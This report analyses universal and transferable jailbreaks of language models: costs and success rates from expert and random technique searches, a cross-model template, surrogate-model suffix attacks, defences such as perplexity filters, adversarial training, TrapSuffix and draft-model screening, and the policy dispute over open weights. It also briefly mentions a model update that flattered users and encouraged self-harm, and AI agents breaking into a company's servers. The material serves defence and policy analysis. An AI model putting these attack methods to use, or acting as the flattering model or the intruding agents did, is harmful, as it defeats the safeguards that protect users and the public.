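The expert red-teamer's choices were universal 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random choices. The expert had no gradients but had a good idea of which techniques usually work. In this test, that experience partly filled the role of gradients in GCG by narrowing an enormous set of candidates to a promising few.

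These results show that open weights aren't necessary for finding universal jailbreaks in commercial models. They don't show whether weights would have made the search cheaper, because no group in the test had access to open weights. An attacker could practise on an open model without paying an API provider or risking a ban, and Angell's results suggest that this would help most if the open model resembled the target. Practice could save little money against Grok, where a jailbreak costs $58. It might help much more against Claude or GPT, where the search found nothing.

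The study used open-weight models, but not to search for the attacks it counted. The team used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests. Three other open models rated the more technical half of the requests, because commercial models often refused to. However, some of the 67 techniques may have come from earlier research on open models.

### What the counts and costs mean

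Many of the 448 jailbreaks on Grok share techniques, so they aren't 448 separate faults. The counts could also be too low. When the team checked its automatic scoring against human judgements of 600 replies, the scoring had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates applied evenly, a combination that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the 75% cut-off.

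The scoring did not check whether the models' answers were correct. But mild requests don't explain the attacks' success. Without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all requests, even in chemistry and explosives, where the expert reviewers disagreed most about how harmful the requests were.

Universal jailbreaks could also exist even if the test finds none. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal on Claude Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would miss every one with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test can therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.3%, but up to about 300,000 of the 10⁸ combinations could still be universal.

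The $14,200 figure is a lower bound that depends on how long the team searched, so a longer search that also found nothing would have raised it. The study reports the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search also found no universal jailbreak.

The cost of jailbreaking the weaker models depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 per jailbreak in Grok's weakest domain, cyber, which appears to be the amount spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding just one jailbreak, allowing for near-duplicates. By that method, Grok's cyber figure is $206, the highest of the four domains in which it failed. Both calculations assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The models rank in the same order under both methods, so the ranking is more reliable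 than the dollar amounts.

### Universal does not mean transferable

FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks separately for each model, so its totals of 448 and 249 don't measure how many transfer. Most of the jailbreaks could have worked only on Grok or only on Gemini.

However, at least 116 of the 500 expert combinations must have been universal jailbreaks on both Grok and Gemini, though not necessarily in the same domain. The 500 combinations produced 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 231 on Gemini, a total of 616, which is 116 more than the number of combinations. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 and 18 were universal on the two models, so there may be no overlap between them.

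None of those 116 or more combinations was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack can evidently carry over between two companies' models and still fail on a third company's. Some individual techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only in some cases.

Each combination was fixed in advance, so an attacker who already had one of the shared jailbreaks could use it as a one-shot attack, but finding one requires trying many combinations on a model to see which succeed. An attacker without the weights of either model could use Grok as the surrogate for an attack on Gemini, or the reverse.

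### One template on 23 models

In another 2026 test, an independent researcher examined transfer directly by trying a single prompt template, into which any request can be inserted, on 23 models from seven providers. The template began as part of an unrelated research tool. The researcher took two or three hours in a chat window to turn it into a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model, and within about three days had confirmed that it worked, without changes for each model, on three of the four leading models then available.

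The main test used 179 harmful requests and counted a reply as a success only if it got a perfect score from an automatic judge. The template succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests to the nine most vulnerable models, which included closed models from Anthropic and Google as well as open models from DeepSeek and Meta. It never succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 5.

This attack was universal and transferable, and it required no access to model weights. On its most vulnerable targets, it did much better than most of the optimised suffixes described earlier. It combined techniques that were already public, as FAR.AI's jailbreaks mostly did.

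The test has several limits:

- The researcher had been reporting the template to developers since September 2025. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak that autumn but answered only 11% of requests in the later test. Some of the low rates may therefore come from fixes aimed at this template or at similar ones.
- The researcher refined the template on leading models of the time, so the rates for some older models may not measure transfer.
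- The results depend on the settings. With extended reasoning switched on, the rate for Kimi K2.5 fell from 99% to 24%, while the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 92% to 99%.
- The seven providers did not include OpenAI.
- The template is unpublished, for good reason, so most other researchers can't repeat the test.

Testing a model against one template reveals little about its overall resistance. Grok 4.5, for example, gave at most one fully harmful answer to the 179 requests in either setting, but Timm and colleagues found 448 universal jailbreaks for it.

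### Why known attacks are a poor way to rank models

If researchers have published more attacks on open models than on closed ones, open models may be weaker, or researchers may simply have tested them more. This is a selection effect. Suppose a model has F faults, and each hour of testing has a probability q of revealing any particular one. After h hours, the expected number of known faults is

F · (1 − (1 − q)ʰ)

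In a hypothetical example, q is 0.5%. An open model with 100 faults gets 200 hours of testing, which reveals about 63 of them. A closed model with 200 faults gets 20 hours, which reveals about 19. Testers find more than three times as many faults in the open model, even though it has half as many.

Open models are more convenient for researchers to study. For example, Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested only open-weight models, so it added only to the record of open models' faults.

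The bias can also run the other way, because popular closed chatbots attract many amateur attackers and their developers pay for a lot of testing. But if a developer fixes a fault privately, it never appears in a public count. The number of published attacks depends on how much people tested a model, what they chose to publish and how many faults it has, and there is no simple way to separate these effects.

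FAR.AI avoided much of this problem by trying the same 1,500 combinations on every model. Its random sample is good evidence that Grok 4.5 was easier to break with these techniques than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But all its targets were closed, so the study can't show how open models compare with closed ones. The comparison may also favour developers who had already trained their models to resist these public techniques.

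No accepted test would settle this question. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. One vendor's attempt, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), doesn't clearly separate open models from closed ones. Its August security scores were 98.0 for Claude Fable 5, 94.7 for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra, 93.2 for an open-weight Qwen model and 92.4 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 Mini. The gaps are small and GPT-5.4 Mini isn't one of OpenAI's strongest models, so this is only weak evidence that open models can match closed ones.

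### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long AISI's experts needed to find a strong universal jailbreak for different systems. "Strong" means that the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The experts succeeded on every system they had tested by then, but open-weight models took far less time than well-defended closed ones.

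Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same work, gave approximate times for several of the comparisons:

| What differed | What stayed the same | Harder case | Easier case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | Biological misuse requests | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes | About 40 |
| Type of request | The model | 5 hours | 10 minutes | About 30 |
| Developer | Biological misuse requests | 5 hours | 30 minutes | About 10 |
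| Open or closed weights | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 15 |

The ratio of 15 comes from FAR.AI's written summary of the talk. Davies doesn't mention it in the transcript, though it may have been on a slide. He called attack time "a pretty rough metric".

Measuring how long experts take to find one strong jailbreak is a good way to address the selection effect, because a model doesn't look worse just for having been attacked by more people. Using the same team also keeps the attackers' skill roughly constant, although the experts presumably improve with practice and learn from other people's public attacks.

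AISI's comparison between open and closed models controls for less than its other comparisons. AISI compared types of request on the same model and developers on the same type of request, but its description of the open-weight comparison doesn't mention holding either the model or the type of request constant. The open models may have come from developers who put less work into safety, in which case some of the difference would remain even if nobody could download the models. Open models also took about as long to break as closed models from less careful developers, or as well-defended closed models outside their best-protected subjects. FAR.AI's results also varied by subject. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

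A fairer comparison would put one open-weight model behind an API with the usual filters. One team of experts would get the weights, and an equally skilled team would get only the API. Both teams would have the same number of hours, and each finished attack would then be tried once on a model that neither team had seen. This would test whether having the weights saves effort and whether attacks found with them transfer better.

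The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) times measure how easily someone can misuse the open model itself, so they don't show whether an attack would transfer to other models. AISI explains that people with the weights can easily remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and that the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Retraining an open model can stop it from refusing, but it doesn't produce a prompt or picture that someone could send to another company's chatbot.

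## What can developers and governments do about attacks that transfer?

In a one-shot attack, the company that runs the target model sees only one prompt, with no earlier failed attempts that could alert it. The company can screen the prompt, train its model to resist such prompts, or check the reply before the user sees it. Researchers have tried each approach, mostly against optimised text attacks on open-weight models.

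### Filters for unnatural text

Lian's group tested a perplexity filter, which rejects text if a language model assigns it too low a probability. The filter stopped nearly all of GCG's gibberish suffixes but almost none of the group's own fluent prompts.

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with five attacks on three open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. On 100 harmful requests, the filter lowered the average attack success rate from 53% to 36%. For GCG on Vicuna, the rate fell from 71% to 9%. AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to develop readable prompts, had the same success rate with and without the filter on all three models.

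This kind of filter also rejects harmless prompts that look odd. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tested one on everyday writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, and it blocked 12% of them. LlamaGuard 2, a language model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, blocked 2%.

Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block many more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks, and its filter catches 90 of the attacks. With a 12% false-alarm rate, it also blocks 11,988 harmless prompts, so fewer than one in 100 blocked prompts is an attack. With a 2% rate, it blocks 1,998 harmless prompts, and about one in 23 blocked prompts is an attack. Raising the filter's threshold for blocking reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

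### Training on known attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right output anyway. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here x is an input, y the correct output, δ the attacker's change and L the model's loss. For a chatbot, x might be a harmful request, δ a suffix and y a refusal. The inner step finds the suffix that works best against the current weights. The outer step adjusts the weights so that suffix stops working, and then the search starts again.

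Training a model against adversarial suffixes takes a lot of computing because the developer must search for new suffixes as the model changes. GCG needs 256,000 trial runs to build one suffix with 500 rounds and 512 candidates per round. A search that uses less computing may miss the strongest attacks. Researchers have also trained models against attacks on the models' activations, which avoids searching for tokens.

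Adversarial training gives only partial protection. Goodfellow's hardened digit network still misread 19.6% of the digits altered to fool an ordinary network. *Defense That Attacks* also found that attacks built on adversarially trained image classifiers transferred better. If that holds for newer models, a developer who hardens a model and releases its weights could be giving attackers a better surrogate for attacking other companies' models.

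McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues write in *STACK* (2026) that no major developer is publicly known to have adopted adversarial training or similar changes to the model itself. They suggest that developers may be avoiding these methods because they are complex or because they can make models refuse harmless requests.

### Traps for suffix searches

Du and colleagues' own defence, TrapSuffix, tries to mislead the attacker's search. The developer chooses a secret set of tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text, then fine-tunes the model as follows:

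1. Take a harmful request with a random suffix, and make a copy in which trap tokens replace part of the suffix.
2. Train the model so that the copy gets a better score by the attacker's own measure, and so that the gradient favours trap tokens. A search should then drift towards them.
3. Keep the copy's score too poor for a reliable jailbreak, and teach the model to give it a harmless reply that doesn't sound like a refusal. Some attack programs stop once the refusals stop, so they finish with a suffix that doesn't work.
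4. Train on ordinary instructions at the same time, so that the model keeps its general abilities.

If an attack succeeds anyway, its suffix may contain trap tokens, which a simple check can spot.

The abstract gives the average attack success rate with TrapSuffix as "below 0.01%", but the results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. That 1% also counts a jailbreak as stopped if its suffix contained a trap token. A separate tally lists 124 jailbreaks that worked on the protected models, 109 of them with trap tokens. If these came from the same 1,500 attempts as the results table, as seems likely, the attacks got harmful answers 8.3% of the time. The 1% applies only if the service also checks every prompt for trap tokens and blocks the prompts that contain them.

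A method designed to produce suffixes that transfer accounted for 91 of the 124 jailbreaks. It worked on about 30% of requests to the protected models, compared with 69% without the defence. All 91 suffixes contained trap tokens.

The researchers took the harmful requests for both training and testing from JailbreakBench, which has only 100, so the defence might do worse on new requests. They also ran GCG on Qwen with a full list of the traps to avoid, and it failed on all 25 requests. But GCG had worked on only 28% of requests to the unprotected Qwen, compared with 94% for the strongest of the five attacks. With only 25 requests, a true success rate as high as about 11% could plausibly produce no successes.

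TrapSuffix uses 15.87 MB of extra memory and adds almost no delay. It lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.7 points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 4.2 for Vicuna. Du's group suggests setting the cut-off for the trap-token check at the 80th percentile of ordinary text, which on its own could wrongly flag up to a fifth of ordinary prompts.

The traps can mislead only a search that runs on the protected model, and a one-shot attacker searches on a surrogate. When the researchers built suffixes on the unprotected models and tried them on the protected versions, the success rate fell to zero by their measure. That is encouraging for a developer who protects a target. They also tested whether adding traps to a surrogate would protect other developers' models:

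| Surrogate | Four open-weight targets, without traps in the surrogate | With traps | Three closed targets, without traps in the surrogate | With traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 10.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.0% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The traps made Llama a worse surrogate, but they did not consistently protect the closed targets (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini). Suffixes built on the trapped Qwen and Vicuna models did contain trap tokens. Another company could look for these only if it had the list of trap tokens, and sharing that list more widely makes attackers more likely to get it.

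### Small models as an early warning

Cai and colleagues use transfer for defense. If a jailbreak built for a large model also works on a tiny one, a company can run each prompt on the tiny model first and check its output. Their two tiny "draft" models have about 125 and 135 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for the largest Llama model they protected.

The draft model writes b replies to the prompt, and LlamaGuard 2 labels each one unsafe (ℓᵢ = 1) or safe (ℓᵢ = 0). The system blocks the prompt if

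(1/b) · Σᵢ ℓᵢ > τ

In the main tests, b was 20 and τ was 0.15, so the system blocked a prompt when at least four of the 20 drafts were unsafe. It can therefore block an attack that works on the draft model only some of the time. If each draft independently had a 30% chance of being unsafe, the system would block the prompt 89% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would block the prompt only 13% of the time.

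A guard that reads the large model's reply can also check what the prompt produces, but it has to wait for that reply. In these tests, it took up to 334 seconds to catch an attack. The draft system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, and LlamaGuard reading only the prompt took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

The better draft model reduced missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with LlamaGuard reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG and 7.74% for AutoDAN. GCG's prompts had worked on the draft models up to 88% of the time, while AutoDAN's mostly worked less than 20%. The system is evidently best at catching attacks that transfer easily. That suits it to one-shot attacks, because a suffix built to work on many models has a good chance of working on the draft model too.

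Transfer may not be the only reason this defense works. One of the draft models, OPT-125M, is a plain text predictor that nobody trained to refuse, so it might produce harmful text when given a harmful request without an attack. Cai's group compared jailbreaks only with harmless prompts. Testing plain harmful requests as well would show how much of the warning comes from the attack itself, although a company would presumably want to block both jailbreaks and plain harmful requests.

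The system blocked 2% of harmless prompts, the same as LlamaGuard alone. An appendix gives 95% accuracy at a slightly more lenient cut-off, so the actual false-alarm rate may be closer to 5%. It could be even higher for legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

An attacker could try to build a prompt that jailbreaks the large model while leaving the draft model's replies harmless. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the models divide text into different tokens, but they didn't test it. Mismatched tokens hinder gradient searches such as GCG but matter much less when an attacker searches by trying out whole prompts. Anyone can download the draft models and test prompts on them.

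### Why good results on old attacks can mislead

An attacker who knows or guesses which filter a service uses will choose an attack that gets past it. A defence's average result over several old attacks can therefore look much better than its result against the attack someone would send. Du's results let us compare the two. The third column takes the most successful of the five attacks on each model and averages over the three models.

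| Defence | Average success of all attacks | Average success of the best attack on each model | Added delay | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 87% | None | None |
| Perplexity filter | 36% | 85% | 0.09 s | 13.1 GB |
| LlamaGuard, reading the prompt only | 26% | 47% | 0.38 s | 15.2 GB |
| WildGuard, reading the prompt only | Under 1% | 2% | 2.3 s | 28.9 GB |
| TrapSuffix, counting traced jailbreaks as stopped | 1% | 4% | Almost none | 0.016 GB |

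The perplexity filter cuts the average by almost a third but hardly affects an attacker who picks the right method. WildGuard, another model trained to recognise harmful prompts, does very well in both columns. But all five attacks were built to beat only a chatbot, not WildGuard as well.

Researchers have also defeated defences with several layers of filters, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that testing such defences with existing attacks can make them look more robust than they are. A better test gives skilled attackers a description of the defence and time to work around it. One-shot attackers can't use the target's replies to learn which filter stopped them, but they can still practise on public filters such as LlamaGuard and WildGuard.

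### Repairs after release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because it had no way to take back the copies.

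The same difference between closed and open-weight models applies to adversarial attacks, though the problem with GPT-4o wasn't one. A company can add a filter to a closed service and protect every customer at once. That doesn't necessarily repair the model, and a filter that detects one suffix may miss the next. With an open-weight model, each business that hosts a copy has to hear about the problem and decide to install the fix.

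People who want harmful answers from an open-weight model will remove its safeguards. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers from the university and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under the search term "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed.

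Old copies of open-weight models also stay available as surrogates. Even if every developer released a perfectly hardened model, attackers could still build suffixes on Vicuna and altered pictures on CLIP. The company that runs the target model therefore has to fix the vulnerability, even when the attack was developed on someone else's model.

Developers can do more before they release the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access first and watches for problems while it can still change its plans. They also discuss removing dangerous material from the training data, so that a model without refusals can reveal less. Some studies found that this filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, but another found it ineffective for gpt-oss.

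Removing dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model would do little to stop attackers from using it as a surrogate. An attacker using GCG, for example, only needs the surrogate to begin its response by agreeing, and gets the actual answer from the target model.

### Disclosure when one flaw affects several companies

Before publishing their 2023 paper and code, Zou and colleagues warned the companies whose closed models they had attacked. The warning gave the companies time to block the suffixes in the paper, but anyone with the code could search for new ones. The paper's method, GCG, did much worse on later GPT and Gemini models, though outsiders can't tell how much the warning contributed.

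Publishing the GCG code also helped defenders, because Du's group and Cai's group could both use it to test their defences. The researcher whose single template worked on models from several companies did not publish it, so other researchers can't test their defences against it.

The more companies an attack affects, the harder it is to set a publication date. Suppose a researcher warns five companies, and each has an independent 90% chance of fixing the problem within three months. The chance that all five will meet that deadline is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Publishing after three months may therefore expose customers of the slowest company, but waiting lets that company decide how long everyone else goes without the details, and another group may find the same attack in the meantime.

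Researchers may also not know whom to warn, because an attack tested on two models could work on ten others, particularly those that resemble the first two. Some developers may not respond to a warning. Mindgard, a security company, told CBS News that it had reported a jailbreak of the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to its developer, Moonshot, and had heard nothing back. Even if Moonshot had replied promptly, it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

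Governments could help by warning developers about new attacks. The UK AI Security Institute already tests models from several companies, so it could try a newly reported attack on all of those models and tell each developer the result. Researchers could then publish success rates and a general description, while only developers and approved testers receive the attack itself.

### The dispute over releasing weights

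Governments could also restrict the release of weights, an idea that gained attention in the United States in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the debate to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over alleged theft of American technology. Some lawmakers had proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. A developer could build one into a closed service but has no reliable way to switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

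In an open letter published on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a group of companies urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM. Three days later, the letter had 77, according to PPC Land (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) listed more than 270, including Google and OpenAI.

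The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They make three arguments about security:

- Many more people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.
- Closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them means that one failure affects a great many users.

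Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he fears someone could use a capable model to weaponise a virus quickly, while defences would take years to develop. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

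Both sides have money at stake. Open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips, as Shepard (2026) points out in *Fortune*, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. The programmer who writes as antirez had no such obvious stake and disagreed with Amodei for different reasons. He considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory.

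The signatories' first argument is well supported on finding weaknesses. Research on open models produced GCG, most of the other optimised attacks, and the defences above. Their claim about repairs is weaker, because a repair reaches only the people who choose to install it.

Hugging Face provides an example of the second argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack. Attackers can use open-weight models just as freely. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

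Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply mentions attacks that transfer, which are a separate reason for concern about open weights. Besides removing an open model's refusals and misusing it directly, people can use it to prepare attacks on other companies' models, including closed ones. Direct misuse becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable, but even a quite weak model can be useful for preparing attacks. Jia's group fooled GPT-5.6 Sol with pictures made on five small public models, and Wu's surrogate had only 14 billion parameters.

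Mandatory tests like those Amodei proposes would therefore probably not stop attackers from finding surrogates. He speaks favourably of industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, and small image encoders would presumably qualify. To keep surrogates from attackers, a government would have to restrict small models that researchers and businesses use for harmless purposes, and it still couldn't recall the ones already in circulation. Such restrictions would also have limited benefit against text attacks, because people have found powerful jailbreaks for closed models through ordinary API access.

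### White-box access for vetted auditors

A company can also let approved auditors work with a closed model's weights without publishing them. The auditors could then run the tests that require weights, while attackers would gain no new surrogate. Governments could make this a condition of releasing the most capable models. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests doesn't specify how much access the testers would have, though their access would largely determine which attacks they could find.

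Auditors with access to several companies' models could also directly measure how well attacks transfer between them. They could build an attack on one closed model and try it on the others, which could reveal a shared weakness before an attacker finds it.

The arrangement has several limits:

- A small group will miss things that a large one would find. If ten auditors each had an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. With 1,000 outside researchers who each had a 0.5% chance, it would be over 99%. Auditors have better access and more time than most outsiders, but there will never be many of them.
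- Someone has to choose the auditors. A company that picks and pays its own may avoid the most critical ones, and a government may favour people it already knows.
- A confidentiality agreement could prevent an auditor from warning other companies about an attack that also works on their models. The agreement would need an exception for such warnings.
- Every person or system with access to the weights is another possible source of a leak, and letting auditors work remotely doesn't remove that risk.
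- An audit covers the version that the auditors tested. For a closed service, they can repeat it after each update. For an open-weight model, they have to finish before the release, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if they find something later.

Vetted access also wouldn't meet some of the needs the letter's signatories describe. Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, without another company's safeguards, and an auditor's report on a closed model would not have provided one.
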